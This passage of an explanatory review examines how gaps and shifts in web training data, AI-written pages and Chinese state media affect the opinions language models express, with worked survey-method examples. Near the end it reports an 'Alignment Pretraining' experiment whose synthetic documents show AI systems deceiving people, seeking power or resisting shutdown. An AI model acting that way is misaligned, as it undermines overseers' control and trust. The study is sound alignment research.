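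As a check, they also repeated the calculation for 66 dates before ChatGPT existed. The largest drop they had found was in communities for idle curiosity, which lost 18 percent of their posts relative to the hobby groups after the release. But these communities had been losing about as much every year before it, so the drop can't be attributed to ChatGPT. One of them is the forum that supplied Olmo 3's quality classifier with examples of good writing.

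Burtch and colleagues found no decline in Reddit's programming communities, and they attribute this to stronger social ties among members. People may keep writing in communities where they value each other's company as well as the answers.

Reddit has made its members' posts much harder to collect. In 2023 it began charging for large-scale access, and many communities restricted posting that June in protest. Reddit licensed its content to Google in February 2024 and to OpenAI in May, then told anyone without an agreement not to crawl the site. In 2025 it sued Anthropic, and later Perplexity and three data-scraping companies, accusing them of taking posts without permission. It also barred the Wayback Machine that year. Copies of posts still circulate, and Ibrahim and Zaki took the ones they used from Arctic Shift, a public archive of Reddit.

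X ended free access for developers in early 2023 and later that year prohibited crawling without written consent. Its owner also develops the Grok models and trains them on public X posts, which rivals can no longer freely collect.

Nobody seems to have measured how these closures changed the balance of opinion in training data, and even the direction of the change is uncertain. Reddit's users have leaned young, male and liberal, so an open corpus with less of Reddit's recent text might be less skewed on some questions.

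### Whether licences give a fuller sample

A developer with a licence could reply that its models have lost nothing. Common Crawl's CCBot keeps only a selection of a site's pages, whereas a licence can supply the whole archive, including dates and votes. Chatbot companies also receive conversations that crawlers cannot reach. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports that about half of US adults use chatbots. Many of them presumably never post in public. If a company trains on their conversations, its sample will include people who were in the coverage gap.

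The argument is mostly right for members of a licensed platform. Their response propensity can come close to 1, except for posts they have deleted, which Reddit requires its licensees to remove. But a fuller record of one platform can make the whole corpus less representative. In the two-group example, A and B began with propensities of 0.5 and 0.3, and true agreement was 46 percent. Suppose a licence now covers a platform whose users are mostly from group A.

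| What the licence changes | Text compared with the start | Agreement in the corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (starting point) | 100% | 41.4% |
| A's propensity rises to 0.9 | 157% | 37.3% |
| B's propensity rises to 0.5 instead | 119% | 46.0% |

The first licence increases the amount of text by more than half but nearly doubles the error, while the second adds far less text and removes the error. Whether a licence makes the sample more representative therefore depends on which platform the developer pays for, and developers have no obvious commercial reason to choose the one that would balance it.

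In *We're Walling Off The Open Internet To Stop AI* (2025), Techdirt editor Mike Masnick says he thinks even the technology site's archive of more than 80,000 articles is worth little to developers who train on billions of documents, so they are unlikely to choose small communities as sources.

Chat logs include more people, but they contain a different kind of text. A father who asks a chatbot how to claim a childcare subsidy shows that he needs one, but not necessarily what he thinks the state should pay for. The logs are also private. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues point out that the logs belong to the model's owner, whereas an answer on Stack Overflow was available to everyone.

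A developer that licenses a platform's data may well have a fuller sample than its competitors and, on some subjects, than the open web used to provide, but outsiders can't check this. Macpherson and Tumadóttir (2026), in *Creating a New Internet Bargain to Preserve Fair Use*, expect exclusive deals and defensive blocking to benefit large developers and rights holders "while shutting out everybody else".

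### What fills the space

The web has not shrunk to match these losses, because new pages keep appearing. Language models now write many of them.

Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, sampled English pages that the Internet Archive first captured in each month from August 2022 to May 2025. They ran the longest paragraph of each page through Pangram, a commercial program that detects machine-written text. By mid-2025, Pangram classified roughly 35 percent of new pages as AI-written or AI-assisted. Pangram made no errors on texts of more than 50 words in the researchers' own tests, and they did not adjust the figure for errors it might make on real pages.

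Bestvater and colleagues at the Pew Research Center used a free version of the detector on English pages from Common Crawl. In July 2026 it flagged 10 percent of all pages and over a third of those published since ChatGPT's release. The second figure covers only pages that carry a date. According to Pew, these are a non-random 10 to 15 percent of each sample. Two teams using different sources therefore arrived at about a third of new English pages, though their figures are a year apart.

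The broadest estimate covers old and new pages in all languages. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, drew 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl archives and estimated that 24 percent of pages contained AI-written or AI-edited text in August 2026, with a 95 percent interval of 22.9 to 24.4. They corrected for the detectors' errors. If a detector catches a share $s$ of machine-written pages and wrongly flags a share $f$ of human ones, the share it flags, $F$, and the true share, $\theta$, are related by

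$$F = s\,\theta + f\,(1-\theta), \qquad \text{so} \qquad \theta = \frac{F-f}{s-f}$$

Visokay and colleagues estimated $f$ from pages archived before 2022, when almost any flag had to be a mistake. To check this, they ran a newer commercial detector on 20,100 of those pages. It flagged two, neither of which was among the 1,593 that the free version had flagged. They estimated $s$ from collections of text of known origin.

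The narrow interval is still misleading. For English-only pages, Visokay and colleagues estimate 32.8 percent, while Pew reports 10 percent from the same archive and detector, a month apart. Pew did not correct for missed pages, but that explains only part of the gap. If $f$ is 1 percent, as Pew's counts for 2021 and 2022 suggest, and $s$ is the 72 percent that Visokay and colleagues measured on one test collection, the correction raises Pew's 10 percent to about 13 percent. It would raise it to 32.8 percent only if the detector detected just 28 percent of the pages that contain AI text.

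Visokay and colleagues probably used a different cut-off from Pew's. Theirs wrongly flagged 4.5 percent of old English-language pages, so it was looser and would catch more lightly edited text. They also used a second detector, but in their fitted model it did hardly better than chance on real web pages, so the estimate depends largely on one program.

The comparisons between kinds of site are more reliable than the totals, since Pew also found far more AI text on .com sites than on .edu or .gov ones.

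| Pages, August 2026 | Estimated share with AI-written or AI-edited text |
|---|---|
| English only | 32.8% |
| No English | 17.0% |
| .com addresses | 29.5% |
| .org addresses | 14.6% |
| .edu addresses | 6.1% |
| .gov addresses | 5.8% |
| Best-connected sites | 11.6% |
| Least-connected sites | 27.5% |

The figure for non-English pages is less reliable, because the detector caught only 36 percent of machine-written text in the non-English test set. The least-connected sites are those that few important sites link to, such as personal pages and the sites of small businesses and local clubs. Machine text is therefore most common in the part of the web where people without institutional backing are most likely to publish.

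These estimates leave out most forum posts and comments, which are too short for the detectors or sit on platforms that Common Crawl can't reach. On Reddit, Ibrahim and Zaki found that the machine-written share of posts rose by only 2 to 3 percentage points more in advice communities than in hobby ones. That figure is the difference between the two groups, and the total share on Reddit remains unknown. They found no such rise in comments, but their detectors missed much of the machine-written text there.

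### An interviewer who fills in the form

Machine-written pages can hide the fact that people are missing from a corpus, much as invented answers do in a survey. When interviewers make up answers instead of interviewing people, which survey researchers call curbstoning, the sample looks complete, whereas unanswered questionnaires would have shown that people were missing. Similarly, a corpus with many machine-written pages stays large and looks like the work of many people, but one model may have supplied the opinions in thousands of those pages.

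As one would expect from this, Dolezal and colleagues found that pages the detector attributed wholly or partly to AI were 33 percent more similar to each other in meaning than other pages were, and that their average score for positive sentiment was about twice as high. They found no significant evidence that the spread of AI text had made the web less accurate or its style more uniform.

Such repetition could reduce a corpus's effective sample size, meaning the number of equally weighted voices it is worth. If a single model wrote 24 percent of a corpus and counted as one voice, the effective sample size could be no more than 17 (1/0.24²), however many people wrote the rest. If three models shared the 24 percent equally, the limit would be 52. Counting each model as one voice is the extreme case, because users give the models different instructions and the answers vary.

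Machine text can also preserve an old gap after the missing people return. In the two-group example, agreement in the corpus fell to 34.7 percent when group B's platform closed. Suppose B finds a new platform and agreement in human-written pages returns to the true 46 percent, but 35 percent of new pages come from a model that reproduces the earlier corpus's level of agreement. Agreement in the new corpus would be 42 percent. A real assistant might shift the figure in either direction, since post-training can change the opinions it expresses.

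The comparison with curbstoning is unfair to many people who use AI to write. Dolezal and colleagues note that AI can help non-native speakers and people who find writing difficult take part in public discussion. If the childminder dictates a complaint in Polish and posts a chatbot's English version, she is still a respondent, although the chatbot may have made her sound more cheerful than she is. Her page would be included in Visokay and colleagues' 24 percent, as would a page that nobody read before it was published, so the share of text that expresses no person's opinion must be smaller than the share written or edited with AI.

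## Opinion surveys of models and the corpora behind them

The people whose text reaches a model differ from everyone else, but that doesn't prove that the opinions the model expresses differ too. To find out, researchers give models poll questions that people have already answered and compare the answers. A few teams have also measured the opinions in the training text, so they can compare the text, the model and the public.

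### How to poll a model

In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) developed a method that many later studies have adapted. Their dataset, OpinionQA, contains 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 Pew Research Center polls. Pew records who its respondents are, so the researchers knew the answers given by each of 60 groups of Americans, such as Democrats, widowed people and people earning less than $30,000 a year.

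The researchers showed the model a question with lettered answers and recorded the probability it gave each letter as the next token, so the model didn't have to write anything. They set aside the option to refuse and rescaled the other probabilities to total 100 percent. They then treated a model that gave 70 percent to "strongly agree" as a population in which 70 percent strongly agree.

To compare a model with a group, the researchers numbered the answers in order and calculated the Wasserstein distance $W$. This is the smallest amount of probability that has to move to turn one set of answers into the other, multiplied by the number of steps it moves. Counting the steps matters because a model that answers "agree" is closer to a group that strongly agrees than a model that answers "strongly disagree". The alignment score over a set of questions $Q$ is

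$$A(D_1,D_2;Q)=\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\left(1-\frac{W(D_1(q),D_2(q))}{N_q-1}\right)$$

where $D_1(q)$ and $D_2(q)$ are the two sets of answers to question $q$ and $N_q$ is the number of options. The largest possible distance is $N_q-1$, so the score runs from 0 to 1, and 1 means identical answers.

Suppose a pollster asks groups A and B from the childcare example how strongly they agree that childcare should be free three days a week. Group B's answers, from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", are 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent, and group A's are 10, 20, 40 and 30. A model's are 70, 20, 10 and 0. For ordered answers, $W$ is the sum of the gaps between the running totals. The model's totals are 70, 90 and 100 percent, and B's are 40, 70 and 90, so $W$ is 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.6. Dividing by 3 and subtracting from 1 gives a score of 0.80.

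| The model's answers | Score with group B | Score with group A |
|---|---|---|
| 70, 20, 10, 0 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 100, 0, 0, 0 | 0.67 | 0.37 |
| 25, 25, 25, 25 | 0.83 | 0.87 |

The last row describes a model that picks letters at random. Its answers reflect no opinion on childcare, yet it scores higher than both models whose answers do, and it appears slightly closer to group A.

### The first surveys

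Santurkar and colleagues compared the opinions expressed by nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, all now long out of date, with those of the US public and 60 demographic groups within it. Every group's opinions were closer to the public's than any model's were. Most models differed from the public about as much as Democrats and Republicans differ from each other on climate change.

The base models' answers were closest to those of political moderates, Protestants, Roman Catholics and people with low incomes. OpenAI's base model davinci scored 0.801 with people earning less than $30,000 and 0.777 with those earning $100,000 or more. OpenAI's text-davinci-003, which was also trained on human feedback, scored lower with the low-income group (0.692) than with the high-income group (0.708). It also matched liberals (0.721) better than very conservative people (0.661). The groups that OpenAI's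 feedback-trained models matched best resembled the workers OpenAI reported hiring to judge answers.

Text-davinci-003 typically put more than 99 percent of its probability on a single option. It gave the most common answer among liberals and moderates and left out the disagreement within both groups. All nine models poorly matched the opinions of people aged 65 and over, widowed people and people who often attend religious services. Telling a model which group to imitate usually brought its answers a little closer to that group's, but the groups it had matched worst generally remained less well matched than the others.

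Santurkar and colleagues suggest that the base models resembled each other because they were trained on text from similar pools of internet writers. This doesn't explain why the models' opinions resembled those of low-income moderates, who, as far as anyone can tell, are not the people who shaped those corpora most. Reddit's users, for example, were mostly young men and leaned liberal.

*Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) offers a more mundane explanation. The researchers put questions from a US Census Bureau survey to 43 models and found that the models favoured answer options in certain positions or with certain labels, such as the letter A. When the researchers shuffled the options to cancel this out, the answers were spread almost evenly across the options, regardless of a model's size or training data. The groups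 whose own answers were most evenly spread therefore looked best represented, as group A does in the last row of the table.

Santurkar and colleagues repeated their analysis with the answer options shuffled, but shuffling can't reveal opinions in a model that answers at random. The apparent closeness of base models' answers to those of low-income Americans is therefore weak evidence about who wrote the models' training text. The liberal leaning of text-davinci-003 is harder to attribute to random answering, because its answers were far from evenly spread across the options.

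Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) extended the method beyond the United States in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*. Their dataset, GlobalOpinionQA, has 2,556 questions from Pew's international polls and the World Values Survey. They tested one assistant from Anthropic and compared its answers with people's, using a distance measure that ignores the order of the answer options. Its answers were most like those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and parts of Europe and South America.

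On some questions, the model was also far more one-sided than any population. When researchers asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy was more important, the model gave the economy a probability of 1.35 percent, whereas 41 percent of Americans, 49 percent of Turks and 83 percent of Russians chose it.

When Durmus and colleagues told the assistant to answer as someone from Russia would, its answers moved towards those of Russians, but some exaggerated Russian views. For example, it called sex between unmarried adults morally unacceptable 74 percent of the time, while about 31 percent of Russians did. Translating the questions into Russian, Chinese or Turkish did not make its answers closest to those of people who speak these languages.

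Most of the assistant's pretraining text was in English and most of its human feedback came from North Americans, so the survey cannot show which of the two caused the Western tilt.

### Newer surveys and reward models

In some kinds of post-training, a reward model scores an assistant's draft answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Its preferences can therefore shape the assistant's opinions. Yang (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, surveyed seven open reward models, partly with 493 questions from OpinionQA. A reward model gives a score $r$ to each possible answer instead of a probability, so Yang converted the scores with the softmax function:

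$$P(a\mid q)=\frac{e^{\,r(q,a)}}{\sum_{c} e^{\,r(q,c)}}$$

How well a reward model matched people overall depended mainly on the model. On PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on chatbot conversations, the score for all respondents together ranged from 0.73 to 0.93. But the groups in OpinionQA ranked in similar orders across the seven models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67, and 0.91 among income groups. The models matched people from the American South and people with less formal education best. Some religious groups and people with more extreme politics ranked near the bottom. Yang found no evidence that prompts could steer the models away from these preferences.

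This ranking is closer to that of the 2023 base models than to that of OpenAI's assistants. It may come from the base models that developers often use to build reward models. It may also result from the way softmax converts scores into percentages. If a reward model scores four answers 2, 1, 0 and −1, softmax gives 64, 24, 9 and 3 percent. Dividing every score by ten keeps the answers in the same order but gives 29, 26, 24 and 21 percent, which is almost even. A reward model with small differences between its scores will therefore appear to represent the groups whose opinions are most evenly divided. Training depends on which answers score higher than others, as Yang notes, so the survey may not reliably show which opinions these models would promote.

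A model can also match a group on every question and still misrepresent it. For example, it could correctly estimate how many people want free childcare and how many want lower taxes, but miss that people who want one tend to oppose the other. Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, using 193 questions from the World Values Survey and ten groups, such as Germans, women and conservatives. They compared a model they instructed to play a member of each group with one that other researchers had trained on each group's Reddit posts. The trained model matched the groups more closely on individual questions. The instructed model was slightly better at reproducing which opinions go together, but neither did this well.

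### When the wording changes the answer

People seldom ask a chatbot to choose from a fixed set of answers. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues argue in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024) that forcing a model to choose can produce opinions it would not otherwise express. Their test case is the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire with 62 propositions and no neutral answer. They found 12 earlier studies that had given the test to language models, ten of which used prompts designed to make the model pick an option.

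Röttger and colleagues gave the test to ten models without such a prompt. Four never chose an option, and even the most compliant model chose none for about a quarter of the propositions. In a sample of 100 of these invalid replies, the model stressed in 95 that it could not express an opinion, and gave arguments for both sides in 63. Demanding an answer, for example by telling the model that the user would otherwise lose their job, made some models answer more often and others refuse more often.

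Small changes in wording also affected the answers. The researchers asked two of the models about each proposition in ten nearly identical ways. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts", but disagreed when asked for its "view". Rewording reversed its answer on 23 of the 62 propositions, and reversed the answer of a model from the French company Mistral on 14. It could move a model further on the compass than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump. Yet both models stayed in the economically left, socially libertarian quarter of the compass under all ten wordings.

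Defenders of these surveys rely on that stability. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) cites work by David Rozado that found models leaning in the same direction on different questionnaires, though it acknowledges that its own results describe only fixed-choice answers. Agreement among questionnaires is reassuring only if the questionnaires are good, and Röttger and colleagues point out that one of the tests Rozado used comes from a website that also offers tests of people's preferences in pets and drinks.

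Other researchers ask the same question in many ways and average the answers, as Ceron and colleagues did with 72 wordings of each policy statement. Averaging deals with inconsistent answers, but not with the objection that users rarely ask a chatbot to agree or disagree. The surveys are better evidence of which way a model generally leans than of how far it leans or what it would write in an ordinary conversation.

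### Counting political documents in a corpus

Ceron and colleagues also looked for a source of these leanings in the training data, and greatly revised their analysis in 2026. They drew random samples from the corpora behind three families of models, Olmo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, leaving out code, mathematics and non-English text. Two language models then labelled each document left-leaning, neutral or right-leaning, based on its vocabulary, its positions and what it covered. If only one model detected a leaning, the document received that label.

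| Training data | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left per right (95% interval) | Correlation with the model's stances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 Mix (Olmo 3, pretraining) | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 (1.73–1.82) | 0.92 |
| Dolmino (Olmo 3, midtraining) | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 (1.59–1.73) | 0.91 |
| RefinedWeb (Falcon 2, pretraining) | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 (2.17–2.38) | 0.88 |
| The Pile (Pythia, pretraining) | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 (2.45–2.66) | 0.66, not significant |
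| Olmo 3's demonstrations (post-training) | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 (5.75–6.90) | 0.96 |
| Olmo 3's preference pairs (post-training) | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 (4.17–4.80) | 0.93 |

The classifier detected no political leaning in about 95 percent of the pretraining documents. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset, by the widest margin in the post-training data, much of which other language models generated.

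The narrow intervals account for sampling error but not for the classifier's mistakes. On 2,923 American news articles labeled by human readers, the classifier found 75 percent of the right-leaning articles but only 59 percent of the left-leaning ones. On 145 documents from an Olmo corpus, it found 89 percent of the right-leaning documents and 81 percent of the left-leaning ones. Since it misses left-leaning text more often, the true ratios could well be higher.

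Errors in which the classifier labels neutral pages as political are harder to allow for. Neutral articles made up 39 percent of the news test, and the test on corpus documents contained none, so neither test shows how often the classifier mislabels ordinary web pages this way. If it mislabeled 2 percent of the neutral pages in Dolma 3 Mix, about a third of the pages it labeled political would be neutral. The ratio would then depend partly on whether the classifier labeled those pages left or right.

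As a check, Ceron and colleagues classified 94 of the most visited US news outlets by the political leaning of their articles, then counted political documents from these outlets in the three corpora that record web addresses. Left-leaning outlets supplied 80 to 86 percent of the documents, depending on the corpus, but they also made up 79 percent of the outlets (74 of 94). This suggests that the corpora roughly reflect the large American news sites, with little sign that collection or filtering shifted the political balance much.

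### From the corpus to the model's stances

A general leaning says little about particular policies, so the researchers also measured support for eight of them. GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, judged whether each document supported or opposed a policy, and the corpus received the score

$$\text{stance}=\frac{S-O}{S+O}$$

where $S$ and $O$ are the numbers of documents for and against. In the RefinedWeb sample, 658 documents supported a larger welfare state and 310 opposed it, which gives 0.36. On 200 documents that two people had labelled, GPT-5.4 mini's judgements of support or opposition had an average precision of 78 percent. The two people did not always agree either, especially on budget cuts.

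The text in all six datasets favored a larger welfare state, environmental protection, an open foreign policy and a liberal society. It opposed free-market economics, budget restraint and limits on migration, and leaned weakly against tough law-and-order policies. The models mostly had the same leanings. Ceron and colleagues compared each model's eight scores with those of its training data and found an average correlation of 0.88 across seven pairings. Five of the seven involve versions of Olmo 3, so the average mostly reflects one model family.

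Pythia is the exception, because its correlation of 0.66 (interval −0.09 to 0.93) is not significant at the usual 5 percent level. With only eight points, a correlation has to exceed about 0.71 to be significant. Ceron and colleagues attribute Pythia's result to its many invalid answers. Pythia is a base model that often fails to follow instructions, so its result neither supports nor contradicts the others.

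Even the high correlations do not show that the corpora caused the models' stances. A general leaning to the left raises four of the eight scores and lowers the other four, so the eight issues provide little more than one piece of evidence. Any left-leaning model will correlate with any left-leaning corpus, whether the model's leaning came from the web, from post-training or from text that another model wrote.

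The corpora also resemble each other too closely to tell their effects apart. Across the eight issues, the four pretraining corpora correlate with each other at 0.96 on average, and RefinedWeb and the Pile at 0.997. If model $M$ correlates with corpus $A$, and $A$ with corpus $B$, then $M$ must also correlate with $B$ at no less than

$$r_{MB}\;\ge\; r_{MA}\,r_{AB}-\sqrt{(1-r_{MA}^2)(1-r_{AB}^2)}$$

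Falcon 2 correlates with its own corpus, RefinedWeb, at 0.88. Its correlation with the Pile, which it was not trained on, must therefore be at least 0.84. Evidence of causation would have to come from corpora that differ in the opinions they contain, or from experiments that change only the text. Ceron and colleagues describe their result as an association.

### Whether a left-leaning corpus is unrepresentative

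A corpus with two left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one can still match the views of the population it is meant to represent. RefinedWeb's score of 0.36 on the welfare state means that 68 percent of the documents that took a side were in favour. If 68 percent of the target population also wants a larger welfare state, the corpus represents them exactly on that issue.

The answer also depends on the target population's country. The classifier's instructions defined left and right by the positions of the two main American parties, so an article in favour of public healthcare would count as left-leaning, although many conservative voters in Britain would agree with it.

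Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues (2025) compared training text with a defined population in *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*. They used a survey that asked at least 1,500 Americans about each of 32 cases before the US Supreme Court. An even split between agreement and disagreement would often misrepresent the respondents' views. For example, 83 percent agreed with the ruling that employers may not fire people for being gay, and 79 percent agreed with the ruling that allowed execution by lethal injection.

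The researchers searched five corpora for documents that mentioned each case or its subject. The language model Llama 3 70B rated from 1 to 5 how strongly each document supported the Court's decision. The researchers also asked eight assistants the survey's questions, 30 times per case. Across the 32 cases, the answers from two versions of OLMo, a forerunner of Olmo 3, correlated with the ratings for their own pretraining corpus at 0.57 and 0.63. Neither version's answers correlated significantly with those of the public, Democrats or Republicans.

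Thirty-two cases give a firmer result than eight issues, and the difference between the corpus and the public suggests that these models learned from an unrepresentative set of documents. But six of the eight assistants correlated significantly with the OLMo corpus, and only the two OLMo models are known to have trained on it. The study therefore can't separate the effect of a particular corpus from the effect of features that web corpora share.

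Its measurements are also rough. The ratings from Llama 3 70B, one of the eight assistants under study, had a rank correlation of 0.68 with a human annotator's. Xu and colleagues found no correlation with OLMo's post-training data, but that data had relevant documents for fewer than half of the cases.

### Chinese state media, an over-represented voice

Some publishers gain influence over a model by being organised enough to fill the web with their text. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied news that the Chinese state writes or selects. They collected 530,694 newspaper articles based on government scripts and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the ideas of Xi Jinping. They then searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open corpus that draws on Common Crawl, for long passages from these articles.

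About 3.1 million documents matched, which is 1.64 percent of the Chinese documents and about 41 times the number that came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, 3 to 24 percent matched, depending on the keyword.

Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites. A developer who excluded those sites would still keep most of the state's text, because other sites had copied it.

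State outlets also have less need to block crawlers or charge readers, since they don't depend on sales the way commercial newspapers do. Censors remove criticism, so critics' text is missing not at random, meaning that its absence depends on the opinion it expresses. Giving more weight to Chinese text would not correct this, since the state's articles would gain weight along with everything else.

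Commercial developers don't publish their training data, so Waight and colleagues looked for traces of Chinese state media in their models' output. They gave several models from OpenAI and Anthropic the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of state media and counted how often the models supplied the rest. The models completed between 3 and almost 10 percent of the phrases, at least as often as they completed phrases typical of other Chinese web text.

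The researchers then asked GPT-3.5 open-ended political questions in both Chinese and English. Nine assistants read the pairs of answers, translated into one language, without knowing which was which. They judged the answer to the Chinese-language question to be more favourable to China's government 75 percent of the time. For questions that had nothing to do with China, they chose it about half the time. The pattern also appeared when the questions came from real users and a language model judged the answers. Because the questions were open-ended, the forced-choice objection does not apply to this result.

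People who write in Chinese may think better of China's government than people who write in English do, regardless of state influence. Waight and colleagues address this possibility with a training experiment on a small open model, in which scripted news made answers more favourable to the government than other Chinese text did. They acknowledge that they cannot tell how closely the experiment resembles the training of a commercial model.

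This result is compatible with the finding by Durmus and colleagues that asking in Chinese did not make a model's answers most similar to Chinese opinion. A question in Chinese makes the model draw more on Chinese text. If the state wrote much of that text, the answers can become friendlier to the government without becoming more like those of the Chinese public.

To test whether the pattern extends beyond China, the team studied 37 countries that are each home to at least 70 percent of the speakers of their main language. The less free a country's press, the more the models favoured its government when answering in the country's main language rather than in English. This held when the team compared against Chinese or Spanish instead of English. Countries with less press freedom differ from others in many ways, so this result is weaker evidence about training data than the work on China.

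The original tests used models from 2023 and 2024. Solomon Messing, one of the researchers, repeated them in 2026 on current models and found that, across 38 countries, answers tended to be more favourable where press freedom was lower (a correlation of −0.89). The newer models also completed far more of the state-media phrases. All of them still described China's leaders and institutions more favourably in Chinese than in English, but DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, was strongly favourable in both languages. Its English answers included official phrases such as "whole-process people's democracy". Comparing languages understates the leaning of such a model and cannot show whether that leaning came from pretraining text or from the developer's later choices.

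## Experiments that change the pretraining text

To test whether training text causes a model's opinions, researchers can change the text, keep the rest of the training the same, and measure the resulting models. Several teams have done this and found that the text can change a model's dispositions, sometimes greatly. But most of them added text written or chosen for the purpose, whereas website refusals remove part of what many different people wrote.

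### Partisan news and Reddit posts

In an early experiment, reported in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) trained two models from 2019 further on political writing. The models were GPT-2, which continues text, and RoBERTa, which fills in blanks. The researchers built six corpora of similar size, with left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning text from news outlets and from Reddit. They filtered out hateful text first because they wanted to study how ordinary political writing affects a model.

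They gave each model the Political Compass Test, the 62-item questionnaire that Röttger and colleagues later criticised. RoBERTa filled the blank in "I ___ with this statement", and the researchers compared the probabilities it assigned to words like "agree" and "oppose". GPT-2 wrote replies, which another program sorted into agreement and disagreement. The test produces a social score from −10 (liberal) to 10 (conservative) and an economic score from −10 (left) to 10 (right).

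Left-leaning text generally moved the models left, and right-leaning text generally moved them right. Left-leaning Reddit posts moved RoBERTa's social score from 2.97 to −3.03, but most shifts were much smaller. On average, Reddit text changed RoBERTa's social score by 1.60 points and news changed it by 0.64. News had the larger effect on its economic score, changing it by 0.90 points compared with 0.61 for Reddit text. Training RoBERTa for longer on more partisan text did not push it to the ends of either scale.

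In most cases, models trained on text from after January 2017, when Donald Trump became president, also ended up further from the political centre than models trained on older text.

The shifts also affected practical tasks. When Feng and colleagues trained versions of RoBERTa to detect hate speech, the left-leaning versions tended to do better when the targets were Black or LGBTQ people, and the right-leaning ones when the targets were men or white people. The differences were mostly a point or two.

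The experiment shows that models can pick up political leanings from ordinary news and forum posts. It is weaker evidence about the effect of the web as a whole, because each model's training ended with writing from only one side.

### Documents about AI systems

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model tends to behave like the AI systems described in its training text. The study compared four 6.9-billion-parameter models, each trained on about 550 billion tokens of mostly web text.

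The baseline model received this text unchanged. For the second model, the researchers used a list of terms to remove documents about AI, which made up 9.3 percent of the main pretraining text, and repeated other documents to keep the corpus the same size. The third and fourth models received the unchanged text plus about 1 percent of synthetic documents, written by language models in forms such as news stories, research papers and science fiction. In one model's synthetic documents, AI systems facing high-stakes decisions act as their developers intend (aligned behaviour). In the other's, they deceive people, seek power or resist shutdown (misaligned behaviour).

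The test had 4,174 questions, each describing a situation in which an AI assistant must choose between an aligned and a misaligned action. In one, the assistant designs its own successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the assistant's own. The researchers wrote synthetic documents to match 2,671 of the questions and none for the other 1,503, to test whether the effect extended to situations the documents didn't cover. They asked every question in eight formats, which included both orders of the answers.

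| Training text | Misaligned choices, questions with matching documents | Misaligned choices, other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 45% | 40% |
| Documents about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

Documents about aligned AI had by far the largest effect, which carried over to situations the documents did not cover. The effect of documents about misaligned AI is doubtful. A model that picked at random would choose the misaligned action half the time, so neither 45 nor 51 percent indicates much of a tendency either way. Tice and colleagues also trained only one model per condition, so they could not measure variation between training runs. The drop from 45 to 9 percent with the aligned documents is probably too large to be explained by such variation, but the six-point rise with the misaligned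 documents might be.

All four models then went through the same post-training, based on Olmo 3's data. When the researchers also instructed them to be helpful, harmless and honest, the baseline model still chose the misaligned action 34 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for the model trained on aligned documents. The model trained on misaligned documents now did better than the baseline. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to target in post-training. If so, adding examples of a behaviour to a corpus doesn't always make the finished assistant more likely to behave that way.

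These differences might shrink with different post-training. The safety examples in Olmo 3's data are mostly about toxic or dangerous requests, not about AI systems that pursue their own goals.

Text seen near the end of training seems to have more influence. When aligned documents were added only in a short extra stage after midtraining, the post-trained model chose misaligned actions 15.2 percent of the time. Adding them throughout training brought the rate to 13.2 percent but took about ten times as much synthetic text. A group's writing may therefore have less influence if it appears in the main pretraining corpus but not in the later mixtures, which in Olmo 3 contain much less ordinary web text.

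### Documents about animal welfare

In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) examined how well such an effect survives later training. They chose compassion for animals partly because developers do little training on it, which makes the effect of new text easier to isolate.

One experiment used two copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an assistant from Meta. One copy trained on about 2,500 synthetic documents, such as institutional reports in which concern for animal welfare leads to better results. The other trained on a similar number of questions with compassionate answers. Both then trained on ordinary instruction data unrelated to animals. A language model scored each copy's answers to 26 questions, using criteria such as whether the answer offered less harmful alternatives.

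| Unrelated examples afterwards | Copy trained on documents | Copy trained on questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% |

The documents' advantage of 36 points had almost disappeared after 5,000 unrelated examples. The first copy also learned from 27 times as many tokens about compassion as the second (5.12 million versus 0.19 million), so the first row does not show that documents work better than questions and answers.

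In a second, better-controlled comparison, Brazilek and Tidmarsh trained one model on documents about animals and another on documents about urban density, produced in the same way. The first scored 55.7 percent on the animal questions and the second 44.8 percent. The animal documents also raised compassion towards people, although they never mentioned people, and this difference was still significant after further instruction training. Brazilek and Tidmarsh list the survival of such effects through later training among their main contributions. This result supports that claim, but the comparison in the table does not.

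The scores may be unreliable because the same model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, wrote the documents and graded the answers. Nobody has yet compared its grades with those of human experts.

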